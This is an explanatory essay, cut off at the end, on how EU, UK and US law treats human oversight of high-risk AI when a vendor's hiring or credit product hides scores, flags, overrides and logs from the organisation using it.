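# Human oversight of high-risk AI when the vendor's product hides outputs, flags or controls

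## Vendors, deployers and the meaning of human oversight

Human oversight of an AI system is supervision by people who can understand how the system operates, judge its outputs, disregard or reverse them, and stop the system. The European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act (the AI Act), a regulation in force since 1 August 2024, requires this oversight for high-risk systems, including software that screens job applicants, scores borrowers or marks exams. Many organisations that use these systems, such as employers, banks and colleges, buy them from vendors. The product may hide its scores and records, fail to flag doubtful cases, or provide no way to reverse a decision. The buyer must then oversee the system without some of the information or controls it needs to do so.

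*AI Act*, the European Commission's online guide to the law, begins its case for special rules with opacity. People often cannot find out why an AI system reached a decision, so they may struggle to tell whether it treated someone unfairly, for instance in hiring. Some of that difficulty is technical. A closed product, meaning one that withholds some of what its user needs for oversight, adds a difficulty that comes from the vendor's choices. For example, the software may compute a score that the vendor has chosen not to display.

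### Who makes the system and who uses it

The AI Act divides responsibility mainly between two roles. The provider, usually the vendor in the cases discussed here, is the organisation that develops an AI system, or has it developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. The deployer is the organisation that uses the system under its own authority. As the legal blog Data Protection Report (2026) explains, the provider is broadly responsible for the product and its documentation, while the deployer is responsible for how the product works in practice, which includes assigning competent people to oversee it. The provider must supply instructions for use that give deployers the information they need to use and oversee the system properly. National market surveillance authorities enforce the Act against both.

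A deployer often controls little more than a login and some settings, because a product of this kind commonly runs on the vendor's servers and reaches the customer through a web browser. The customer can enter a job description, set a few requirements and create staff accounts. The vendor keeps the model, the cut-off points and the record of each run, and can change them. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act, describes providers "retaining effective control" over a system "through a platform or a web interface". That passage is about generators of intimate images, but the description fits hiring software just as well.

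A deployer dissatisfied with such a product cannot easily fix it. Data Protection Report notes that substantial modification is not generally possible with an off-the-shelf tool built for one function. If a deployer does substantially modify a tool, it takes on the provider's much heavier obligations. So does an organisation that repurposes a general-purpose AI tool for a high-risk use, for example by building an agent on top of a chatbot to sift CVs.

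An organisation can also become a provider by putting its own name or trademark on someone else's high-risk system, although the European Commission notes that a contract may allocate the obligations differently. A company that has its logo placed on a vendor's ranking tool could therefore legally become a provider while seeing no more of the tool than it did before.

### A hiring product that shows 500 of 10,000 applicants

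An invented case will serve as the running example. A retailer advertises jobs and receives 10,000 applications. A hiring product bought from a vendor ranks them all and shows the retailer's recruiters the top 500. The recruiters read these and decide whom to interview. The product doesn't show them scores, reasons for the ranking, or any of the other 9,500 applicants.

The retailer could truthfully tell a regulator that a person chooses everyone it hires. It is equally true that 95% of the applicants left the process without any person looking at them. To oversee the product and not merely work from its list, the retailer would need four kinds of access, all of which it lacks:

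- Outputs. An output is what the system produces about a case, such as a score, rank, label, recommendation or decision. The product gave every applicant a rank, and very likely computed a score to arrive at it. The recruiters can see that 500 people made the list, but not how far apart the applicants were or who came 501st.
- Flags. A flag is a signal that marks a case as doubtful or unusual and sends it to a reviewer, the person whom the deployer assigns to carry out oversight. A CV in a layout that the software read badly would be a good candidate for one. The retailer's product raises none, so a garbled application sinks down the ranking along with the weak ones.
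- Controls. These are the means to act on an output or to halt the system. The most important is the override, a reviewer's act of replacing or reversing an output so that it no longer determines what happens. The recruiters can pass over someone whom the product favoured. They cannot bring back someone whom it dropped, nor can they move the cut-off or stop a ranking that has gone wrong.
- Logs. A log is a record that the system makes automatically of its operation, for example when it ranked an application and which version of the software did so. If a rejected applicant complains six months later, the retailer has nothing to consult.

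A product may restrict only some of the four kinds of access. One vendor may display scores but offer no way to change a result, and another may allow changes but keep no usable record of them. A buyer therefore has to ask about each kind separately, because asking whether a product "supports human oversight" is too general to be much use.

### Why the product is high-risk

A system can be classed as high-risk in two ways. The first is to be a safety component of a regulated product, such as a machine or a medical device, or to be such a product itself, where EU product law requires an outside body to assess the product. The second is to have a use listed in Annex III of the Act, which names particular uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services and benefits, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and democratic processes.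 Lawyers call the systems on this list stand-alone systems. Being classed as high-risk subjects a system to requirements but does not ban it.

The list includes recruitment and selection, such as filtering applications and evaluating candidates. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) give the example of a matching tool very similar to the retailer's product. The tool compares CVs with job descriptions or past hiring data and generates scores, rankings such as a "top 5", or labels such as "high fit". Recruiters can review, override or supplement its recommendations, but the Commission still classes it as high-risk because its rankings are a primary input to the decision and could push down or exclude, for example, candidates with disabilities. The retailer's recruiters have less freedom than those in the example, so the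 case for classing their product as high-risk is stronger.

The software also doesn't have to make the final choice. The Commission interprets evaluating candidates to include any system that "appreciably influences the decision-making process", and presenting a shortlist is enough.

The Commission treats human oversight as a requirement for high-risk systems, and a vendor cannot avoid that classification by arguing that a human decides. Classification depends on the system's intended purpose, which is the use the provider describes in its instructions, sales materials and technical documentation. A person's involvement does not change that purpose, so it "has no effect on the classification of the system as high-risk". This reasoning seems right, because a tool for ranking applicants has the same purpose whether a recruiter studies the list for a week or approves it in a minute.

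Human involvement does count in one narrow place. Article 6(3) of the Act lets a provider exempt a listed system that meets at least one of four conditions:

- it performs a narrow procedural task;
- it improves the result of work that a person has already completed;
- it detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing a completed human assessment unless a person properly reviews the matter;
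- it performs a task that merely prepares for an assessment.

The work people do around the system can help show that its task is that limited. According to Data Protection Report, under the draft, tools that extract the contents of CVs or schedule interviews can qualify for the exemption. The provider must document its assessment and register the system, and it cannot use the exemption if the system profiles people.

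Article 6(3) refers to systems that pose no significant risk of harm, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". A vendor might argue that its tool influences nothing as long as recruiters make up their own minds. On Data Protection Report's reading, the Commission rejects this argument, since its draft appears to treat the four conditions as exhaustive and to leave no general exemption for harmless systems. The dispute hardly matters for the retailer's product, because recruiters cannot make up their own minds about the 9,500 people they never see.

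The European Commission also tries to block some ways round the rule. If a vendor splits its product into modules that read CVs, compare them and draw up the list, the Commission would assess the combination as a single system. Nor can a vendor avoid the rule by excluding high-risk uses in its terms of service if its marketing promotes them. However, the provider classifies its own system before putting it on the market, subject to supervision by the authorities. A deployer may therefore receive a ranking tool that its vendor has wrongly treated as exempt.

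All of this rests on a draft that the European Commission published for comment on 19 May 2026. The Commission later extended the comment deadline from 23 June to 23 July. In September the Commission's *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, a page run by its help desk for the Act, still listed the text as a draft awaiting formal adoption. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act high risk classification 2026* (2026), a software vendor's commentary, reports that the Commission intends to adopt the final version by the end of 2026.

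The guidelines will not be binding even once adopted, because only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. Secure Privacy still expects market surveillance authorities to start from the Commission's reading, so a provider who departs from it would need well-reasoned documentation. The draft covers only classification. The Commission has promised separate guidelines on what providers and deployers of high-risk systems must do, and others on how responsibility passes along the supply chain.

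### When the rules begin to apply

The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026 to stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2027 to AI in regulated products. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, widely known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed both dates. The rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems, including the retailer's hiring product, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products.

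The European Union said it delayed the rules mainly because the technical standards explaining how to comply were late, as were the national bodies that would supervise and assess providers. The Commission had proposed that the rules start only once the standards were ready. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), a law firm's summary, the Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, insisted on fixed dates instead. The rules may therefore take effect before the standards are ready. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, lists one published standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, with the rest still in development.

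Other parts of the Act kept their original dates. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) lists duties, in force since August 2026, to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system and to label deepfakes. These duties do not give a recruiter access to a score.

For closed products, the Act's treatment of existing systems may matter more than the new dates. If a high-risk system is already on the market when the rules begin to apply, the Act covers its operators, including deployers as well as providers, only if the design changes significantly after that date. (The Commission's draft guidelines still give the old cut-off of 2 August 2026, which the amending regulation has replaced.) Cuatrecasas explains that once one unit of a given type and model has been lawfully marketed, the provider may keep selling units of the same design without new obligations.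 This exemption is temporary for systems intended for public authorities, whose providers and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030.

Suppose the retailer's vendor put its ranking product on the market in 2025 and leaves the design unchanged. The retailer could still be using it in 2029, with the same 500 names on the screen, and the Act's high-risk rules would not apply to either company. A significant change to the design would bring the vendor under the full requirements, including a formal assessment that the product meets them. Vendors update software often, so whether the rules apply will depend largely on which updates count as significant. Rebuilding the product to show scores and let recruiters restore rejected applicants might well count, which gives the vendor a reason not to do it.

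## What the EU AI Act asks of vendor and deployer

Once the AI Act's high-risk rules cover a product, the vendor must design it so that people can oversee it, and explain in writing how to do so. The deployer must follow those instructions and assign people to oversee the system. The deployer's duties depend on the vendor having met its own, which the vendor of a closed product has not done.

### From the vendor's instructions to the deployer's staff

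According to *Article 13*, a page of the European Commission's online edition of the Act, a high-risk system must be transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The article also ties the degree of transparency to the duties that provider and deployer each have to meet, so a product is not transparent enough if it shows a deployer too little to meet its own legal duties.

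The provider must also supply instructions for use. Article 13(3) lists the required contents, including the system's intended purpose, its expected accuracy and any known circumstances that could put fundamental rights at risk. Some items are required only conditionally, such as information that helps deployers interpret the output ("where applicable") and performance figures for particular groups ("when appropriate"). The requirement to describe human oversight measures, including the technical ones that help deployers interpret outputs, has no such qualifier, so a manual that doesn't mention oversight is incomplete.

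Article 14 governs the design of the system. Paragraph 3, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, allows two types of oversight measure, used alone or together. When technically feasible, the provider can build a measure into the system before sale, such as a button that restores a rejected applicant. The provider can also identify a measure appropriate for the deployer to carry out, such as having a second recruiter read a sample of the rejections.

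That choice concerns only the means. Whichever means are used, Article 14(4) requires the provider to supply the system so that reviewers can do five things, "as appropriate and proportionate". The retailer's hiring product, which shows recruiters 500 of 10,000 applicants without scores or reasons, falls short on most of them.

- Reviewers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limitations and monitor it for anomalies and malfunctions. The recruiters see 500 names and no sign that the software misread anyone's CV.
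- They must be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Training can help with this even when the product is closed.
- They must be able to interpret the output correctly. A place on a list, with no score or reason attached, gives them little to interpret.
- They must be able to decide not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output. The recruiters can ignore a name on the list, but they cannot reverse a rejection.
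- They must be able to intervene in the system's operation or halt it safely, with a stop button or something similar. The recruiters can stop opening the list, but the ranking carries on without them.

A vendor would probably defend its design with the words "appropriate and proportionate". It might reasonably argue that recruiters don't need 10,000 raw scores, and that a simple way to open and restore rejected applications would do. But that argument is about how to provide oversight, so it doesn't help a vendor whose product offers no way to reverse a rejection.

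Technical infeasibility is an even weaker defence for hiding scores. In *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) explain that recruitment software usually extracts information from a CV, scores the applicant against the job description, ranks everyone by score and produces a shortlist. Since the software has already calculated the score, the vendor only has to change the interface to show it. Explaining the score can be much harder, particularly if the vendor built its product on another company's language model. Punzi and colleagues, who worked with a bank's software and compliance teams, found that such a vendor may struggle to get the technical information it needs from the model's maker, which weakens the deployer's oversight. The vendor is still legally responsible for the hiring system.

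Technical standards will partly determine how much access is enough. According to the European Parliament's research service, a system that conforms to a harmonised standard is presumed to comply with the corresponding requirements once the EU has published the standard's reference. Most of these standards are still unfinished, so vendors designing oversight features are working from the general wording of Article 14.

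The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the deployer's duties. Deployers must take appropriate technical and organisational measures to use the system according to its instructions (paragraph 1) and assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support" (paragraph 2). They remain free to organise their own resources and activities when implementing "the human oversight measures indicated by the provider" (paragraph 3).

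Those last words make the deployer's duty depend on the vendor's work. The provider decides what the measures are, and the deployer may decide how to carry them out. None of the three paragraphs requires a deployer to devise its own measures when the provider has indicated none. The deployer has a separate duty to monitor the system "on the basis of the instructions for use", so thin instructions weaken that duty too.

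### Three readings of the deployer's duty

Suppose the retailer assigns two well-trained recruiters to oversee a product that gives them almost none of the information or controls they need. Whether the retailer has complied depends on how one reads Article 26. No court has ruled on the point, and the Commission has not yet issued its promised guidelines on deployers' duties.

**A deployer that assigns oversight without the means to carry it out is in breach.** On this reading, the retailer has broken Article 26(2). A recruiter who cannot reverse a rejection has no authority over it, and one who cannot see the rejected applications lacks the necessary support. The retailer also chose the product and could have bought another one or none. Article 26 applies the duties to use suitable input data and to keep logs only to the extent that the deployer controls the data and logs. It sets no such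 limit on the duty to assign oversight, which might mean that lack of control is no excuse.

A simpler explanation for the missing limit is that the drafters didn't need one, because a deployer always controls whom it assigns, how it trains them and how much time it gives them. "Authority" most naturally means authority inside the organisation, such as a recruiter's right to depart from the software's list without asking a manager. DLA Piper's *Human Oversight in Automated Decision-Making* (2026), a law firm's commentary, takes the wording to focus on what the deployer controls in its own operating environment, including who reviews decisions, how long they have, how the organisation measures their productivity and where they take disagreements. A deployer cannot supply an override on the vendor's server. Article 14(4) also places the duty to enable reviewers on the vendor, and reading "authority"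 to include that override would move the duty to the deployer. That broader reading is convincing only where the deployer could have given its reviewers the means and failed to.

**The deployer owes only staffing and organisation.** *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) comes close to this view. It analyses how the Act handles systems that act with little supervision, but its argument applies to high-risk systems generally. Article 14 requires providers either to build in oversight measures or to specify measures for deployers. Deployers must follow the instructions, but the paper argues that this general obligation "does not clearly extend to establishing complex oversight mechanisms". It reads the monitoring duty as requiring only passive observation, and suspension when risks arise, which leaves competent staff as the only explicit oversight obligation. The paper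 concludes that deployers do not have to implement the measures that providers must specify. It treats this as a weakness of the Act, since deployers are closest to what the system does in the real world.

The conclusion goes further than the argument supports. Article 13(3)(d) puts the oversight measures in the instructions, and Article 26(1) requires the deployer to use the system in accordance with the instructions. Oversight is presumably part of use, so the deployer has to carry out the measures. Article 26(3) supports this reading, because a freedom to organise resources "for the purpose of implementing" the measures presupposes that the deployer implements them. If the deployer had no such duty, a provider could satisfy Article 14(3) by writing down measures that nobody was obliged to perform, which would do little to minimise risk.

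The more cautious half of Gardhouse and colleagues' argument is harder to answer. If the vendor's instructions only tell customers to "ensure appropriate human review", almost any arrangement satisfies them. Article 26(1) requires only "appropriate" measures, so a deployer could dispute an expensive one. The deployer's duty is only as definite as the vendor's wording, and vendors have a commercial reason to stay vague, because a product that requires hours of checking is harder to sell.

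Reducing the duty to staffing also creates a practical problem. Bauer (2026), in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, argues that Article 14 requires that a person can in fact override the system, but an outsider can observe only procedure, such as whether someone was assigned and trained. Bauer, who runs a compliance advisory firm, cites a study in which 40 clinicians diagnosed torn knee ligaments from MRI scans. Automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with AI assistance. If clinicians defer to wrong AI output even with the scan in front of them, a training certificate is weak evidence that recruiters who cannot open the applications will catch the system's errors. This is a good reason for authorities to look beyond staffing records, but it does not show that Article 26(2) requires deployers to supply what the vendor left out.

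There are good grounds for saying that the vendor's product itself breaks the Act, because Articles 13 and 14 set requirements for the system and its instructions, and the provider has to meet them. It is only partly right that the deployer must notice and act, because Article 26 contains no general duty to audit a product's design before using it. The article bars public authorities from using a high-risk system that they find missing from the EU database, but it sets no equivalent rule for private deployers, and it doesn't require any deployer to refuse a product because an override is missing.

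Under Article 26, a deployer that has reason to consider that using the system as instructed may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights must inform the vendor and the authority and suspend use. A missing button doesn't trigger this duty by itself, but evidence that the software misreads the CVs of applicants with disabilities probably would, especially if nobody can restore the applicants it rejected. Deployers are less likely to find such evidence when the product shows them less.

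The Act's text best supports dividing responsibility between the vendor and the deployer. The vendor is responsible for access that the product should have given. The deployer is responsible for its staff, for carrying out whatever measures the instructions contain, and for acting on signs of risk.

### Four cases

*The access exists but is switched off.* In this example, the retailer's product can list the rejected applicants with their scores and has a button to restore them, but the retailer's administrator hid that page because recruiters got through the shortlist faster without it. If the instructions describe the page as an oversight measure, the retailer has breached Article 26(1). Even if deployers owe only staffing, it would be hard to say that these recruiters had the necessary support. If the instructions never mention the page, the case against the retailer rests on Article 26(2)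 alone, and the vendor is also at fault for leaving the measure out.

Fault depends partly on who controls access to the page. If the vendor reserved it for customers on a more expensive plan, the retailer's plan would lack something that Article 14 may require in every copy sold for this purpose, and the main fault would shift back to the vendor. A retailer that had turned down a cheap upgrade would still find it awkward to explain why.

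*The instructions leave a measure to the deployer.* In this case, the vendor instructs customers to have a recruiter read a random sample of 200 rejected applications after each ranking, and to stop relying on the ranking if many of them look wrongly rejected. This takes ten hours at three minutes an application. Article 26(1) requires the retailer to do it, contrary to the view that deployers need not implement such measures. The retailer is free to organise the work, so it can choose the recruiters and spread the reading over a week, but it cannot cut the sample to 20 to save time.

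The measure works only if the recruiters can open the rejected applications. The retailer may have copies if candidates applied through its own careers site. But if the applications went straight to the vendor's server and the product hides them, the retailer cannot follow the instruction. In that case the measure is not "appropriate to be implemented by the deployer", which Article 14(3)(b) requires it to be, and writing it down does not fulfil the vendor's duty.

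*The vendor supplies neither access nor an oversight measure.* This is the hiring product as first described, with instructions that don't mention oversight. The vendor has breached Articles 13 and 14, and the retailer has no measure to implement. The retailer can still train its recruiters about automation bias, let them depart from the list and give them someone to report problems to. Although these steps don't help the 9,500 applicants whom no one sees, they satisfy Article 26(2) on the reading defended above.

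Even without the vendor's help, the recruiters have one of the powers in Article 14(4), which is to decide not to use the system. They could read every application for a vacancy with 60 applicants in three hours, but 10,000 applications would take 500 hours, which is presumably why the retailer bought the product. If the retailer keeps using the product, it may be complying with its staffing duty while exercising very little oversight. The retailer must also watch for signs of risk, and a large employer with a legal department would find it hard to claim later that it never noticed the gap in the instructions.

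A vendor's claim that its product is not high-risk doesn't settle the matter, because classification depends on the product's intended purpose. The exemption in Article 6(3) is also unlikely to apply, because it excludes systems that profile people. Profiling means using automated processing to evaluate personal aspects of someone, such as their performance at work, and ranking applicants by their likely suitability for a job looks very much like profiling.

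Article 26 binds the deployers of high-risk systems, whether or not the vendor accepts the classification. The retailer could therefore have duties that the vendor denies exist, including a duty to follow oversight instructions that the vendor never wrote. Honest mistakes about classification are fairly common. Gardhouse and colleagues cite a study in which experts could not conclusively classify nearly 40% of 106 uses of AI. Ranking CVs is a clearer case, because the Commission's draft guidelines use it as an example of a high-risk system. Market surveillance authorities can evaluate a product that its vendor has classified as not high-risk, so the vendor's classification may not stand.

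If the vendor is right that its tool is not high-risk, perhaps because it only copies names and dates from CVs into a form, Articles 13, 14 and 26 do not apply. The vendor can then hide the product's outputs, flags or controls without breaching those articles.

### The fundamental rights impact assessment

Article 27 requires some deployers to assess, before first using a high-risk system, how that use may affect people's fundamental rights. According to *Obligations on deployers*, a summary by the law firm Taylor Wessing, the duty covers public bodies and private companies that provide public services, for most of the uses listed in Annex III. It also covers deployers that use AI to assess creditworthiness, or to assess risk and set prices for life and health insurance.

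The retailer is outside this group. A public hospital that bought the same product to hire nurses would be inside it, although its applicants face the same ranking. Gardhouse and colleagues criticise the scope as too narrow because systems for managing employees and private educational systems raise comparable questions of fairness. The retailer may still have to carry out a data protection impact assessment. Under Article 26(9) it must use the vendor's Article 13 information for that assessment, so gaps in the instructions would cause trouble there too.

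The hospital would have to describe the people likely to be affected, the specific risks to them and what it will do if those risks materialise, including its arrangements for complaints. It must also describe how it implements the oversight measures in accordance with the instructions for use. This requirement is further evidence that deployers are not free to ignore the provider's measures, because it would be odd to make a hospital explain how it implements something optional. As in Article 26, the hospital depends on the vendor's instructions. If they contain no oversight measures, the hospital can describe only those it has devised itself.

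On 16 November 2026, the European Commission published a draft of a standard questionnaire for this assessment (*Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*). Its AI Office developed the draft with input from the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights. The questionnaire follows the structure of Article 27(1), which includes the description of oversight. A draft explanatory notice covers, among other things, how the deployer's assessment relates to the provider's obligations, which matters for anyone with a closed product. The Commission is taking comments until 15 January 2027 and has invited deployers to try the draft on one of their own systems.

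From 2 December 2027, deployers will have to use the final template, notify the market surveillance authority of the results and update the information when circumstances change. The form can't give the hospital an override, but if the hospital cannot answer the oversight questions, it could learn this before deployment, when it can still refuse the product. If it deploys the product anyway and answers honestly, the authority will have a written statement that the hospital's reviewers cannot reverse a rejection.

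### Fines

Under Article 99, a provider that breaches its obligations under the Act and a deployer that breaches Article 26 face the same maximum fine of €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter XII*, an online copy of the penalty rules with the 2026 amendments marked. For small and medium-sized companies, including start-ups, the maximum is the lower of the two figures. The 2026 amendments extended this to small mid-caps, which are somewhat larger companies.

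Under these rules, the maximum fine is €600,000 for a small vendor with an annual turnover of €20 million and €60 million for a retailer with a turnover of €2 billion. If authorities treated oversight without the necessary means as the deployer's breach, the retailer, as deployer, would face by far the larger penalty, even though it could not repair the product.

Authorities do not have to impose the maximum fine. They must consider, as appropriate, factors including the number of people affected, whether the infringement was intentional or negligent, how far the company cooperated, and its degree of responsibility given the technical and organisational measures it took. A retailer would have a good case for leniency if it had trained its recruiters, followed the instructions and pressed the vendor for access, though it might not have breached Article 26 at all. It would not have a good case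 if it had hidden the page of rejected applicants to save time.

Giving an authority incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in reply to a request carries a separate fine of up to €7.5 million or 1% of turnover. So if an authority asks about oversight, the retailer should say more than that a person chooses everyone it hires.

The impact assessment required by Article 27 is mandatory, but Article 27 is not on the list of provisions that carry the €15 million ceiling. As amended, Article 99 requires member states to set penalties for any infringement of the Act, so the penalty for skipping the assessment will depend largely on national law. Each state also decides how far to fine public authorities, which make up a large part of those required to do the assessment. The rules are stricter where the AI Office supervises the system, which Gardhouse and colleagues explain is the case when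 one company develops both the system and the general-purpose model beneath it. The European Union's amendments let the AI Office fine the operators it supervises for breaching any applicable provision, including those not on the list.

### Products marketed before the start date

If the retailer's product qualifies for the Article 111 exemption for existing systems whose design has not changed, Articles 13, 14 and 26 and the fines for breaching them do not apply. The bans on prohibited AI practices still do.

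The exemption depends on when the first unit of a product's design reached the EU market, not on when the deployer buys it. A retailer could sign a contract in 2028, after the rules for hiring systems have begun to apply, and receive a 2025 design that is exempt from them. Anyone buying such a product after 2 December 2027 therefore has reason to ask when the vendor first marketed that design and what it has changed since.

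The retailer may find it hard to check whether the product is exempt. Article 13 requires instructions to list changes that the provider planned in advance, but an exempt product need not come with such instructions. If the vendor redesigns the ranking model on its own server, the change may bring both companies under the Act. The retailer would then have the duties in Article 26 because of an update it neither requested nor saw, and might not realize it.

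The 2030 deadline for existing systems "intended to be used by public authorities" gives public bodies more certainty, but not complete certainty. It clearly covers a tool built for public authorities to assess benefit claims, but it may not cover a general hiring product that the vendor sells mostly to shops and also to a few town councils. The vendor could argue that it never intended the product for public authorities in particular, while a council would reply that the vendor had sold the product to a public authority.

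## Laws that already require human review of vendor decisions

A vendor may keep an old system outside the AI Act's high-risk rules for years by leaving its design unchanged, but data protection, discrimination and consumer credit laws have no such exemption. Some of these laws already require people to review automated decisions, and others require the organisation making the decision to give its reasons. Both duties are hard to meet when the vendor's product hides outputs, flags or controls.

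### Human involvement under the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has applied since May 2018. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The preamble's examples are the automatic refusal of an online credit application and "e-recruiting practices without any human intervention".

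An organisation may still make such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. If it relies on a contract or consent, the controller (the organisation that decides why and how to process the data) must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their view and contest the decision.

Guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities adopted in 2018 limit deployers' usual defence that Article 22 doesn't apply because a person made the decision. Spain's authority, the AEPD, quotes them in *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*: oversight must be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture", and the person doing it needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. If staff routinely apply automatic profiles without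 influencing the result, the decision is still solely automated.

The AEPD turns this into a checklist. The reviewer needs the power to alter the outcome, suitable training, freedom from pressure to agree with the machine, and the practical means to intervene. Those means include software that allows intervention before the decision takes effect, information about what shaped the result, and enough time. The authority gives the example of a reviewer who must check 100 reports of 100 pages each every day, which works out at 21 pages a minute.

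Under this test, the retailer's decisions about the 500 applicants on the list are probably not solely automated, because recruiters read those applications and choose among them. Nobody reads the other 9,500. Even if the retailer chose to interview from a list of 500, that human choice involves no assessment of the people left off the list, and recruiters cannot change the list's length in this product.

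The ranking may still be lawful. The 2018 guidelines give the example of an employer with tens of thousands of applications, where automatic sifting may be necessary to produce a shortlist and would then fall within the contract exception. The retailer can reasonably claim the same exception. If it does, it must provide human intervention to any rejected applicant who asks for it, and a recruiter who cannot open or restore an application cannot intervene.

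### When a supplier's score is itself the decision

Many deployers buy only a score from a company that holds the data and the model, then make the final decision themselves. In the SCHUFA case (C-634/21), the Court of Justice of the European Union decided when Article 22 applies to the company that produces the score (*Judgment of the Court (First Chamber)*, 2023).

SCHUFA is a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay loans. A lender refused a loan to a woman, called OQ in the court papers, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA what data it held about her and requested that it erase some entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but cited trade secrecy and refused to reveal which factors it had used or how it weighted them. It added that its customers made the actual decisions. The data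 protection authority in Hesse took no action against SCHUFA, and OQ appealed to a court in Wiesbaden, which referred the case to the EU's Court of Justice in Luxembourg.

The Court of Justice held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision when the score plays a "determining role" in whether someone gets credit. It interpreted "decision" broadly enough to include the result of a calculation. It also relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding that banks refused a loan in almost all cases where the score was too low.

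The Court's main reason was that the opposite answer would leave a gap. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, OQ could not demand an explanation from SCHUFA, because SCHUFA would not have made a decision. She could not get one from the bank either, because the bank "generally does not have it". This is the basic problem with closed products, and the Court solved it for the applicant by placing the duty to explain on the company that has the information.

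MediaLaws' *The Schufa ruling* explains that the German court still had to establish whether the score determined the refusal and, if so, whether an exception applied. Verfassungsblog (2023) notes that it was far from obvious that a score could be a decision, and that the Court relied on the German court's description of how strongly lenders draw on it. The outcome could therefore differ for a lender that often departs from the score.

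When a bank follows a score it cannot explain, the judgment requires the score's supplier to have a legal basis for automated decisions and to provide the safeguards. It doesn't give the bank a right to see how the score was calculated. The bank could try to make the score less decisive by having staff assess each application properly, but they would need other information as a basis for disagreeing with it.

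The retailer's legal position depends on whether its vendor is a controller or a processor, which handles data on a controller's instructions. SCHUFA was a controller passing scores to other controllers. A vendor that ranks applicants only on its customer's behalf is normally a processor. In that case the automated rejection of the 9,500 is the retailer's decision, and the retailer owes them the explanation and the human intervention. If the vendor is a controller, perhaps because it scores people from a database it keeps for its own purposes, the reasoning in SCHUFA would apply directly to the vendor. In either case, splitting the process between two companies does not take the ranking outside Article 22.

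### Explanations and trade secrets

The GDPR also entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2025, case C-203/22) explains what that information must contain and what happens when the company says it is secret.

A mobile phone operator refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her credit too poor. The Austrian data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the logic of the assessment. The company went to court, claiming a trade secret, and lost in 2019. It had told CK only that it gave certain social and demographic data about her "equal weighting", and the information it supplied suggested that her credit was good. The city authority responsible for enforcing the ruling then declined to enforce it, although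 the company had told her nothing more. A Vienna court appointed an expert, who thought that CK needed the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and comparable scores from the six months before and after hers.

The Court of Justice held that CK was entitled to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data to reach the result. A company must explain even a complex process, but a formula or a description of every computing step is not enough, because most people could not understand it. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result.

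The Court rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied access when it would reveal a trade secret. A company that considers the information protected must give it to the data protection authority or a court. That authority or court, not the company, then weighs the interests and decides how much a person such as CK may see.

The phone operator in CK, like the banks in SCHUFA, did not produce the score, and the order to explain it was addressed to the company that did. The retailer is in a worse position if its vendor is a processor, because the retailer itself must then explain. A useful explanation might tell an applicant that two more years of shop experience would have put her on the list. To work that out, the retailer would need at least her data, her rank and a way to rerun the ranking with one fact changed. The product offers none of these. Saying that the vendor considers the information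 confidential would not be a complete answer, since the retailer would have to produce it for any authority or court that asked to weigh that claim.

The GDPR gives the retailer some leverage over the vendor. Article 28 requires a contract that obliges the processor to help the controller respond to people's requests, as far as possible, and to supply the information needed to show that the processor meets its duties. Refusing to say anything about a ranking is hard to reconcile with those obligations. But the right to an explanation belongs to the applicant, and neither judgment requires a vendor to build a review screen for the recruiters.

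### The United Kingdom

Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has since loosened its rules on automated decisions. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with new Articles 22A to 22D, which took effect on 5 February 2026. Organisations may now make significant decisions solely by automated means on most of the ordinary legal grounds for using personal data, with tighter limits for sensitive data such as health records. They must still inform people about the decision and let them comment on it, obtain human intervention and contest it.

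Under UK law, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement", and an organisation assessing this must consider how far profiling produced the result. A British retailer no longer needs to show that the ranking is necessary for a contract. It must still provide a person who can intervene for a rejected applicant, so the missing restore button causes the same problem as in the EU.

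### California and Colorado

California's privacy regulator, the California Privacy Protection Agency, has written one of the more exact definitions of human involvement. Its regulations cover technology that replaces human decision-making, or substantially replaces it, in significant decisions about matters such as jobs, loans, housing, education and health care. Technology substantially replaces human decision-making when a business uses its output to decide without human involvement. To count as involved, a person must:

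- know how to interpret and use the output to make the decision;
- review and analyse the output and any other information relevant to making or changing the decision;
- have the authority to make or change the decision on the basis of that analysis.

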